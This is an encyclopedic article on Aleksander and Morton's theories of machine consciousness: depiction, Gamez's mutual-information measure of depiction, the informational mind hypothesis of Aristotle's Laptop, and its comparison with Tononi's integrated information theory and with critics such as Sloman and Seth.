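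The two designs are also compatible, since a workspace could broadcast depictions. Aleksander noted in 2009 that Franklin, Baars and Ramamurthy had proposed adding a "stable, coherent perceptual field" to the global workspace, which would bring it closer to his own requirement. He and Morton also accepted that the workspace has support from neuroscience. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had identified a network of brain areas, including the prefrontal cortex, whose relation to areas carrying out unconscious processes fits the workspace theory. The chapter's tests can't show which architecture better explains human consciousness, because they apply only to the form of a system's representations.

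### Objections to depiction

Each section of the 2008 review had a single, unnamed author. Aleksander was one of the review's nine authors, so it was not fully independent of the work it discussed, although the section on the chapter refers to him in the third person. That section's author judged the enterprise extremely successful for the most part and raised two objections, but did not consider either "damning".

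The reviewer also objected to the suggestion that people could know the world perfectly if their senses were not so weak. The reviewer argued that perceivers actively organise their experience, so better senses would not remove the interference this causes. Depiction is easily compatible with this point, because in the face example the content of the inner state already depends on where the perceiver chooses to look. In their 2007 paper on vision, Aleksander and Morton attributed the grain of experience to the perceiving machinery rather than to the world.

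The other, more fundamental objection is that depiction seems to require self-consciousness and not just simple experience, because to feel that one is at the centre of a world "out there", one has to be "here". The reviewer thought this might be a bonus, giving Aleksander and Morton more than they had aimed for. But it would be a problem if a newborn or a simple animal can feel something without locating itself in a world.

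There is also a gap between the axiom and its mechanism. In the face example, (0,0) marks a direction of gaze, and nothing in the network represents the viewer. If that is enough for depiction, the mechanism avoids the objection but does not satisfy the axiom, in which "I am in the middle" of a world. To account for the "I", the network needs some representation of itself, which muscular indexing does not provide.

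Calì objected from the psychology of perception. When one object partly hides another, people see the hidden shape as complete, whatever they remember or expect. Calì took this as evidence that perception is independent of memory, and concluded that designers should revise an architecture in which the memory module supplements the perceptual one. The objection applies mainly to the frontal and space levels, because an eyefield state needs only a brief trace of recent glimpses, which the perceptual module holds by itself.

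Calì also argued, against a robot model by Chrisley and Parthemore, that movement is coordinated with appearances but does not determine them. The objection could extend to muscular indexing, but it does little to weaken it, because eye position determines where the network stores the image of the ear, not what the ear looks like.

### Gamez's measure of depiction

Whether a neuron contributes to a depiction was at first a matter for the designer's judgement. Gamez proposed a way to calculate it, in the thesis that Aleksander later examined. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another. If *N* is a neuron's activity, *S* the activity of a sensory layer and *P* the activity of a layer that represents body position, the neuron's degree of depiction is

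*D* = min{*I*(*N*; *S*), *I*(*N*; *P*)}.

Gamez explained the choice of the minimum with two imaginary neurons. One shares 1,000 units of information with vision and 0.1 with movement, while the other shares 10 with each. Adding the values would favour the first neuron, 1,000.1 to 20, although it behaves almost like a camera. Multiplying them would give a tie at 100. Taking the minimum gives 0.1 and 10, which favours the second neuron, the one that responds substantially to both.

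Gamez applied the measure to a simulated network of 17,544 neurons that moved a virtual robot's eye. He injected noise into the visual and motor layers and recorded the other neurons' responses to find which neurons carried information about each layer. Only the neurons in two layers, one for red objects and one for blue, shared information with both vision and eye position. On his reading of Aleksander's theory, activity in those two layers would be conscious.

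Aleksander's and Tononi's theories can score the same neuron very differently. In an example of the proposed system descriptions, a neuron shares about 1.009 units with visual input and 0.994 with eye position. It therefore scores 0.994 under Aleksander's theory but zero under Tononi's, because it lies outside the part of the network that Tononi's theory counts as conscious.

The minimum can also mislead because it treats each signal separately. Suppose a stimulus is present half the time and, independently, the eye points in a certain direction half the time. A gaze-dependent neuron that fires only when both conditions hold shares about 0.31 bits of information with each signal. A neuron that fires when either condition holds gets the same score, even though it also fires when the eye points in that direction and no stimulus is present. A better measure would have to account for how the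 neuron responds to the two signals together.

Gamez treated the mechanisms as possible correlates of consciousness and was reluctant to follow Aleksander in identifying neural activity with conscious sensation. He did not regard a high score as proof of experience. The scores are predictions that researchers might compare with robots' own reports, if robots become able to give them.

### Virtual machine functionalism

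Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does. Aleksander and Morton took their example from the philosopher Ned Block, who described a functionalist system as a state machine. Its pain state is whatever state makes it likely to say "ouch" and to move into certain other states, and the code for that state can be anything.

Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley called this view "atomic" in 2003 because it treats everything in a mind at a given time as a single state. But someone with a headache may also be thinking about phoning a doctor, cooking a meal and paying the bills. Their alternative, virtual machine functionalism, treats the mind as many state machines running at once. A virtual machine, such as a chess program, can be studied without reference to the hardware that runs it.

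Aleksander and Morton accepted that minds are virtual machines. Many physical structures could support the same virtual machine, so a theory needs some way to narrow the possibilities. Sloman and Chrisley did this with layers of processing, from simple reactions to the management of thought. Aleksander and Morton restricted the code, requiring states that represent the world in detail and from the organism's viewpoint.

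That restriction need not show in behaviour. Aleksander conceded that a conscious system and a non-conscious one could behave identically during a test. He argued that phenomenal states could still help a robot to learn and adapt, because a programmer writing rules would have to foresee too many situations. This engineering claim is reasonable and experiments could test it, but a system is not conscious just because it learns better.

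In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman rejected machine consciousness as a research goal because he considered the word "consciousness" too confused for science. For example, a sleepwalker who opens a door seems conscious, having seen the handle, but also seems unconscious, being asleep. Sloman proposed studying the many capacities of different minds instead, and held that once these are explained, nothing about consciousness will be left to explain.

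He also distrusted introspection as a guide to mechanism. A voltmeter can't be wrong about what its reading is, but that reading may differ from the actual voltage. Depiction is vulnerable to this objection because it uses muscular indexing to build an inner state as wide and detailed as the scene people feel they see. Yet people often fail to notice large changes in a scene, a phenomenon called change blindness. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë argued that the detail may be mostly in the world, where the eye can fetch it when needed. If they are right, an engineer who builds the full inner picture has explained something that people only seem to have.

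### The hard problem

The hard problem, as the philosopher David Chalmers calls it, is to explain why physical processes come with any experience at all. Philosophers often illustrate it with zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no experience. Loosemore (2009) writes in *Consciousness in Human and Machine* that if zombies are conceivable, the hard problem is to account for whatever they lack. For Aleksander and Morton, the problem is that scientists can find correlations between body and mind but can't prove that the physical implies the subjective.

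Their answer comes from automata theory, which already describes how a physical structure relates to a state structure. For example, the wiring of the three-neuron network that learned to hold 111 and 000 allows eight states, but training determines which are attractors. Another network with the same wiring could learn different attractors, and a computer program could reproduce the same states without any neurons. A state structure therefore depends on a physical machine but is not identical to it. Aleksander suggested that this flexible relationship could overcome difficulties in both physicalism and dualism. He described physicalism as the belief that mind and brain are the same thing, and dualism as the belief that they are unconnected or only weakly connected.

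The comparison fails for the hard problem. Anyone who knows the network's wiring and the contents of its lookup tables can work out every transition, so the physical facts imply the state structure. Chalmers claims that experience cannot be derived in this way. A zombie would have the same neurons as its human twin, and therefore the same state structure, including depictions of a world "out there", but no experience.

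Aleksander recognised that automata theory was not enough, writing that it leaves researchers to show how a machine's states can become subjective. He and Morton offered iconic learning and muscular indexing to do this. But they explain "subjective" as reflecting reality "as sensed from the point of view of the organism". Muscular indexing can make a state subjective in that sense, but so can the mapping software in a robot vacuum cleaner. Chalmers asks whether being in such a state feels like anything, and neither iconic learning nor muscular indexing gives a reason to think it does.

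## Aristotle's Laptop and the informational mind, from 2009

By 2009 Aleksander and Morton had a design for states that represent the world from a viewpoint, but no way to measure how such a state differs from a picture in a camera. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provided a measure. It defines information as the reduction in uncertainty when one of several possible outcomes occurs. A fair coin toss gives 1 bit because it has two equally likely outcomes, and a fair die roll, which has six, gives about 2.58 bits.

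Morton took part in this turn to information from early on. Imperial College London's *Emeritus Professor Igor Aleksander* lists a 2009 article by Aleksander, Gamez and Morton, "Information or logic in modelling conscious systems". The choice between information and logic in its title resembles a contrast Aleksander drew in 2007 between machines that run algorithms and fine-grained neural systems whose internal states have "sensation-like characteristics".

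### The informational mind hypothesis

*Aristotle's Laptop* was the first volume in World Scientific's series on machine consciousness. According to the publisher's notice on Conscious Robots, it considers whether the philosophy of mind would have developed differently if Aristotle, who had no science of information to draw on, had declared that the matter of mind was information. Aleksander and Morton draw on that science to examine how true the common assertion that "mind is information" is.

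The publisher lists ten chapters. They begin with an overview, Shannon and models of brain cells. Later chapters cover imagination in networks with feedback, information integration and vision, and the book ends with Freud's unconscious and Aristotle's idea of the soul.

The book's central claim is the informational mind hypothesis, which Gamez quotes in full in *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness*. The hypothesis identifies an entity's mind with "the state structure of specialized parts of a neural brain (living or artificial)". A mind is therefore distinct from both the tissue and any single firing pattern. This definition excludes some parts of the brain from the mind and allows a machine to have a mind.

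The state structure must come from iconic learning. Gamez points out that this doesn't require a neat picture anywhere in the network, as long as training maps the data onto the neurons consistently. Aleksander and Morton contrast iconic states with more abstract codes, such as a single neuron that stands for a whole object. They argue that iconic states mirror the world's layout, changes over time and causal relationships, so an organism can use them flexibly to reason and plan.

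The specialised areas must also use depiction to compensate for the body's movements. Depiction is also the book's explanation for why people have a single visual experience, even though the brain represents colour, movement and objects in many separate maps. Aleksander and Morton suggest that signals about movement and posture connect the maps, so that the red in one and the cup in another belong to the same region of space.

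Finally, the connections within these areas must integrate enough information to make each state unique and indivisible. Uniqueness lets a state generate information, and indivisibility lets it represent causal relationships. The hypothesis requires "sufficiently high values" of integration but gives no figure, so it can't settle borderline cases.

### Integrated information theory

Aleksander and Morton adapted uniqueness and indivisibility from IIT. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) starts from the observation that any conscious state is one of an enormous number of possible states and is also a whole.

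He illustrated the first feature with a photodiode, a simple light sensor, facing a blank screen. When the screen lights up, the photodiode enters one of its two states, which gives 1 bit of information. A person looking at the same screen gains vastly more information, because they rule out darkness and every other picture the screen might have shown.

But a large number of states isn't enough for consciousness. A camera chip with a million photodiodes has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, which amounts to a million bits of information, but nobody thinks it is conscious. No photodiode affects any other, so the camera would work just as well if someone cut the chip into a million pieces.

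Tononi's quantity Φ measures how much information a system integrates. To calculate it, a researcher divides a group of elements into two parts, A and B, makes A's outputs random, and measures how much information B's responses carry about them. The researcher then swaps the roles of A and B, adds the two results, and repeats the process for every possible division. Φ is the total for the division where that total is lowest relative to the capacity of the smaller part.

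Two neurons are enough to show the difference between having many states and integrating them. If each neuron copies its own last output, the pair has four possible states, but neither neuron affects the other and Φ is 0. If each copies the other's last output, the pair still has four possible states, but 1 bit passes in each direction and Φ is 2.

### Uniqueness and indivisibility

Uniqueness is the information gained when a system is in one state rather than any other. A system of four binary elements has 16 possible states. If all are equally likely, learning which state the system is in gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single binary element.

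Training makes some states more likely than others. Suppose it raises the probability of one state to 1/2, and the other 15 share the remainder equally, at 1/30 each. The average information, or entropy, is then

*H* = ½ log₂ 2 + 15 × (1/30) × log₂ 30 ≈ 0.50 + 2.45 = 2.95 bits.

Gamez uses probabilities here to interpret what Aleksander and Morton mean by uniqueness. On his interpretation, finding the trained system in its learned state gives only 1 bit of information, while finding it in any other state gives about 4.9 bits. This is awkward because it means that training makes the states that represent the world less informative than the ones that represent nothing.

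Indivisibility increases with training. Untrained weightless neurons fire at random, so no neuron's output influences another's. After iconic learning, each neuron's output depends on the outputs it receives, and the network's state results from these interactions. The hypothesis requires both properties, but more training can increase indivisibility while reducing the other. Gamez notes that the best balance for a given system is unclear.

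### Measurements on trained networks

Aleksander and Gamez (2009), in *Iconic Training and Effective Information*, had already tried to measure the information in trained networks. They used effective information, a related quantity from David Balduzzi and Tononi that measures how much a system's present state reveals about its earlier state. Their networks had 98 × 98 (9,604) weightless neurons and learned pictures of Einstein, Mandela, Obama and Sarkozy. Aleksander and Gamez put each network into a starting state and let it settle.

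A network of 9,604 binary neurons has 2⁹⁶⁰⁴ possible states. If a quarter of them lead to each face, a network that settles on Einstein could have started in any of 2⁹⁶⁰² states. The effective information is 9,604 − 9,602 = 2 bits. In general, a network that settles equally often into *t* learned states generates at most log₂ *t* bits, so it would need over a million learned pictures to generate 20 bits.

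| Connections per neuron | Where the network settled | Effective information |
|---|---|---|
| 32, at random | One of the four faces | 2 bits |
| 6, at random | Obama, Sarkozy, or a blend of Einstein and Mandela | 1 bit for the blend |
| 25, to a 5 × 5 neighbourhood | From random starts, mixtures of the faces | More than 2 bits; exact figure unknown |

The network with local connections generated more information than the first one, but its mixtures of faces matched nothing it had been shown. Aleksander and Gamez therefore advised caution in treating integration as a measure of consciousness. The result also supports including iconic learning in the later hypothesis, since a highly integrated state doesn't necessarily represent the world.

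They then added an input layer that worked like a retina. When shown part of Sarkozy's face, the network filled in the rest, but it learned less about what was actually in front of it. They had to balance memory and input by trial and error. The effective information was again only 2 bits, although Aleksander and Gamez expected a calculation for each step to give a considerably higher figure.

Effective information and Gamez's version of uniqueness can also give opposite results. In an untrained network that fires at random, all states are equally likely, so uniqueness is at its maximum. But any state could have come before the present one, so effective information is zero. Making the hypothesis precise would require choosing between the two measures.

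Aleksander and Gamez did not calculate Φ for these networks. Gamez puts the practical limit for Tononi's algorithms at about 20 elements, which can be divided into two parts in 524,287 ways. For 9,604 neurons, the number of ways has 2,891 digits. In 2011 he and Aleksander published a faster measure, liveliness, which uses the causal relationships between neurons to find the areas of greatest integration. It approximated Φ reasonably well in some of their test networks, but no one can check the approximation in networks too large for calculating Φ.

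### Gamez's comparison with IIT

Reviewers who discussed the book's theory wrote mostly about its relationship to Tononi's. Stephanie Wical (2014) was an exception. She reviewed the book for *Online Information Review* and recommended it to universities that teach consciousness studies or the history of science. She singled out the chapter on Shannon for its information about people at Bell Labs and MIT. Aleksander and Morton replied to the reviews in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* with *Authors' Appreciation of Reviews* (2014).

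Gamez's review in that journal is the most detailed. He found the book highly readable and its models useful for illustrating ideas about the brain. The models are much simpler than a brain, however. A typical one is a single layer of 98 × 98 neurons that learns black-and-white images, whereas human vision uses many maps in different brain areas. Aleksander and Morton made clear that the models are not exact simulations.

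Gamez thought the informational mind hypothesis improves on IIT in several ways. IIT identifies consciousness with integrated information, and even a stone's internal states integrate a little information, so IIT seems to imply panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere. Tononi could set a minimum value of Φ for consciousness, but consciousness would then no longer be identical to integrated information. The informational mind hypothesis excludes stones because their states are unlikely to be depictive.

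However, adding any condition to IIT makes it apply to fewer systems, so excluding stones doesn't show that depiction is the right condition to add. Gamez also objected that a brain in deep sleep still integrates some information. This case is difficult for Aleksander and Morton too, because a sleeping brain keeps its learned state structure. They need to add that the structure must be active, and explain what activity involves.

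The hypothesis also uses a richer concept of information than IIT does. Gamez followed the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who defines information as meaningful data, and concluded that IIT is a theory about data rather than information. Iconic states can plausibly count as meaningful because they have relationships to one another and to the world. Gamez acknowledged that this is an advantage only if there are independent reasons to think that consciousness depends on meaning.

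His other comparison concerns what people are conscious of. Tononi proposed that each experience corresponds to a geometric shape in a space with many dimensions. Gamez doubted that anyone could use such a shape to predict an experience. He also thought the proposal failed to explain why people don't constantly have completely new and indescribable experiences. Iconic learning offers an explanation, since states that come from the senses will recur in familiar forms. This would also explain why hallucinations consist of familiar kinds of sensation, such as sounds and colours.

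Supporters of IIT might not accept that the contents of experience must come from the world. Negro (2023) concluded in *Consciousness and Content from the Perspective of the Integrated Information Theory* that IIT implies a form of phenomenal intentionality theory, the view that consciousness explains mental content. Aleksander and Morton instead explain content by how the network learned it. IIT's supporters would still have to explain why hallucinations are familiar. They could say that learning shapes the brain's connections and so its experiences, which would give learning much the same role it has in *Aristotle's Laptop*.

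### The offline copy

In iconic learning, a network's states are connected to the world when it learns them, but it can enter them again later without input, as in dreams or imagination. Gamez imagined a system that learns a sequence of iconic states. An engineer copies it and runs both systems offline in a different environment. They go through identical states, so presumably they are equally conscious. This makes it hard to explain why the learning, and not just the state, matters to consciousness, and it supports Tononi's view that consciousness depends on a state's structure.

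Aleksander and Morton could answer that the copy's states also come from iconic learning, since the engineer took them from a system that had learned them. But filling a network's lookup tables at random could, in principle, produce exactly the same entries by chance. That network would go through the same states without having learned anything.

A better answer would give learning a smaller role. Learning can explain how a network acquires states that fit the world, and why one of those states represents Fred rather than someone else, without determining whether the network is conscious. Aleksander and Morton would then have to drop the part of their definition that requires a mind to be "created through iconic learning". The remaining conditions, depiction and integration, would apply equally to the original and the copy.

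### Non-conscious processing and possible tests

A theory of consciousness also has to explain why so much of what a brain does is not conscious. The book's chapter on the unconscious is about Freud, and describes mental states that become inaccessible because they carry strong negative emotions. Gamez objected that it leaves out the cases experimenters usually study, such as driving without awareness and blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to objects they say they can't see.

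Driving is a difficult case for the hypothesis. A driver who is thinking about something else still represents the road and the steering wheel, and to stay in lane has to allow for head and eye movements. If those representations are depictive, depiction can occur without consciousness. Gamez suggested that the driver's representations might not be iconic or depictive, or might be less unique and indivisible than conscious states. They might also belong to a separate state structure that is inaccessible to the conscious one. The hypothesis isn't yet specific enough to determine which of these explanations is right.

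Experiments on binocular rivalry could help test the hypothesis. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture but the person is conscious of only one at a time, so researchers can compare how the brain processes the two. If the hypothesis is correct, the brain states for the unseen picture should lack some features of an informational mind. If those states combined the picture with eye position as fully as the states for the seen picture do, depiction could not explain why the person is conscious of only one.

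Such a test needs measurements that don't rely on the experimenter's judgement. As Gamez put it, a state isn't depictive just because it is linked to a layer that someone has labelled "motor data". His formula can score depiction, and existing algorithms can measure integration. Iconic learning has no comparable measure, though he suggested that graph theory or category theory might provide one.

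The early experiments that Gamez cited tested only the idea that Aleksander and Morton took from Tononi. In one, UnCheol Lee and colleagues found in 2009 that the anaesthetic propofol reduces the brain's capacity to integrate information. This supports a link between integration and consciousness, but not iconic learning or depiction.

### Biological neurons

Success in human experiments would not show that a machine with the same mechanisms is conscious. Gamez warned that an informational mind might be necessary for consciousness but insufficient without biological neurons. Experiments could hardly settle the matter, because they measure consciousness through behaviour such as pressing a button. Gamez (2014), in *Are Information or Data Patterns Correlated with Consciousness*, explained that such measurements work only for systems people already agree are conscious. A computer's reports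 don't generally count as measurements of consciousness.

Tononi had no such reservation. He attributed consciousness to any mechanism that generates integrated information, whether "built of neurons or of silicon chips" (quoted by Gamez in *Information Theories of Consciousness*). Aleksander and Morton's phrase "living or artificial" also allows for artificial minds.

Anil Seth, who with Clowes had criticised the axiomatic method, takes the opposite view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers real artificial consciousness unlikely along current trajectories, but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Aleksander and Morton's networks are somewhat brain-like, with neurons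 and feedback, but nothing in them has to keep itself alive.

Gamez was more cautious than Seth in that he left open whether biology matters, but in practice he was more willing to attribute consciousness to machines. He proposed attributing it to anything that fits within the limits of what researchers can show to correlate with consciousness in the human brain, and he expected this to include many artificial informational minds. If biology does matter, his rule would count some machines as conscious when they are not, whereas Seth's view risks denying consciousness to machines that have it.

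### Aleksander's work after 2012

Aleksander continued to work on machine consciousness after the book. Imperial College London describes two later projects and does not mention Morton in connection with either. One concerns cognitive phenomenology, the idea that there is something it is like to understand or think about something. Philosophers disagree about whether this experience is distinct from sensory experience, and Aleksander's work favours the view that it is.

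Aleksander's other project rejects what he calls reductive approaches. He argues that most claims to machine consciousness come down to algorithms, which differ in kind from the "dynamic and emergent" events in a brain. He thinks such algorithms have a doubtful future because they can't explain the mechanisms of consciousness. He discussed this work at a conference in Gothenburg in 2017. It continues the preference for fine-grained neural systems that he stated in 2009.

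But Aleksander's own networks were mostly computer simulations, and a simulation is also an algorithm. He could reply that the programmer writes only the rule for a single neuron and that the network's attractors emerge from training. That would mean some algorithms do produce the dynamic, emergent behaviour he requires. He could avoid using a program by building the network out of memory chips, as his group did with WISARD, but the chips could go through the same states as the simulation. If a mind is a state structure, as he and Morton proposed, the change of hardware should not affect whether the network has one.
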